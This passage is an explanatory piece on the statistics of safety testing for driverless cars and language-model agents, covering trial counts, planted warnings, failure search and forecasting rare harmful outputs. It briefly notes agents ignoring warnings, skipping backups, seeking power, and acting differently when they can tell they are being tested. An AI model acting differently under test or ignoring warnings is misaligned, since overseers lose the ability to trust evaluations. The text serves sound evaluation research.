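If a system passes n trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, that limit is about 1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 470 trials in total to support the 1% figure.

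Testers can learn much more from the same number of jobs if they put a warning in each one. Suppose a warning appears in 1% of database jobs. Three hundred random jobs would include only about three warnings, and an agent that obeyed all three could still be ignoring as many as 63% of warnings in general.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Clean trials with a planted warning | Clean trials on random jobs |
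|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores fewer than 10% of warnings | About 30 | About 3,000 |
| Agent ignores fewer than 1% of warnings | About 300 | About 30,000 |
| Agent ignores fewer than 0.1% of warnings | About 3,000 | About 300,000 |

Planted warnings reduce the testing needed here by a factor of 100, but they have to resemble real ones. The agent also has to behave as it would in real work, and it may not if it can tell it is being tested.

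Standing precautions are easier to test because every job calls for them. If an agent makes a backup in each of 300 random jobs, it probably skips the backup in fewer than 1% of jobs. Testers can learn this without waiting for a database change to fail, but they have to inspect the agent's actions, because a skipped backup doesn't show in the result of a successful job.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, estimated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate, as in the same rule, gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

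Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now close to the 275 million, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. The 275 million applies only if nobody dies in a crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. It also assumes the miles come from one unchanging system. Strictly, the count would restart with each software release, although most releases change little and some of the earlier evidence carries over.

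The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but the freeway incidents suggest that trips by a fleet are not. The 13 construction-zone entries in April and May happened on only three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. A thousand clean trips past one well-marked closure are also much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand past different closures. Similarly, testing a language-model agent on 300 rewordings of one warning could amount to only a few independent tests.

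### Searching for failures

Testers can run fewer trials if they focus on situations in which the agent is likely to fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed an early version of this approach in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A finished agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained a program to predict dangerous starting conditions from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. They then tested the finished agent mostly on the conditions the program predicted were dangerous. They gave each result less weight the more they had favoured its starting condition, so they could still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. In simulated driving and in controlling a humanoid body, the method found failures and estimated their rates many times faster than random testing.

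The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that gradually learns to control a body. The method would not have helped much with the school-bus fault because, according to Waymo, earlier software did not have it. A search also covers only the conditions the simulator can produce. If the simulator never generates a closure marked by widely spaced cones, the search will not find that the car drives between them.

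### Forecasting from a small test

A company may test an agent on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use results from such small tests to predict failures after release. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it during the test. This chance is negligible for most requests, and the few riskiest requests account for much of the danger.

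For each request, the researchers transform the probability p of the harmful answer into

−log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, this value rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the test results and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 test requests has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. Extending this trend gives a chance of one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, one in about 460 for the riskiest of 100,000, and one in 60 for the riskiest of a million. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but a million requests would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could hold when the number of requests grew by up to a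 thousandfold, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

The forecast assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers and that the trend among the riskiest requests continues beyond the test. A new kind of danger would break both assumptions. Missed precautions are also harder to forecast than harmful answers, because an agent can skip a backup through many different sequences of actions, and its later steps depend on how the database responds. Researchers therefore can't just look up the probability of one particular text. Testers could estimate the chance of omission by running each job many times, but then the forecast would save much less testing.

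### Comparing systems in use

Neither incidents nor these tests provide a comparison of similar systems that learned from different amounts of data. Rival driverless cars also differ in their sensors, maps, cities and remote staff. Successive releases of Waymo's software are more alike, but each changes several things at once, and the school-bus fault came with a later release.

A developer of software agents could compare two versions of the same pretrained model, one fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations and the other on 10,000, with the same share of demonstrations containing warnings in each set. The developer would continue only if both versions did equally well on routine jobs. It would then assign incoming jobs to the two versions at random and count how often each tried to continue past a warning, with a barrier to stop any dangerous action before it did harm.

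Comparing how often two versions of a system ignore warnings would take a great deal of work. If one version ignored 1% of warnings and the other 2%, the developer would need about 2,300 warnings per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one job in 100 contained a warning, that would mean about 230,000 jobs per version. Planting a warning in every job would reduce this to 2,300 jobs per version, but the result would then apply to planted warnings, and the developer would still have to check a sample of real ones.
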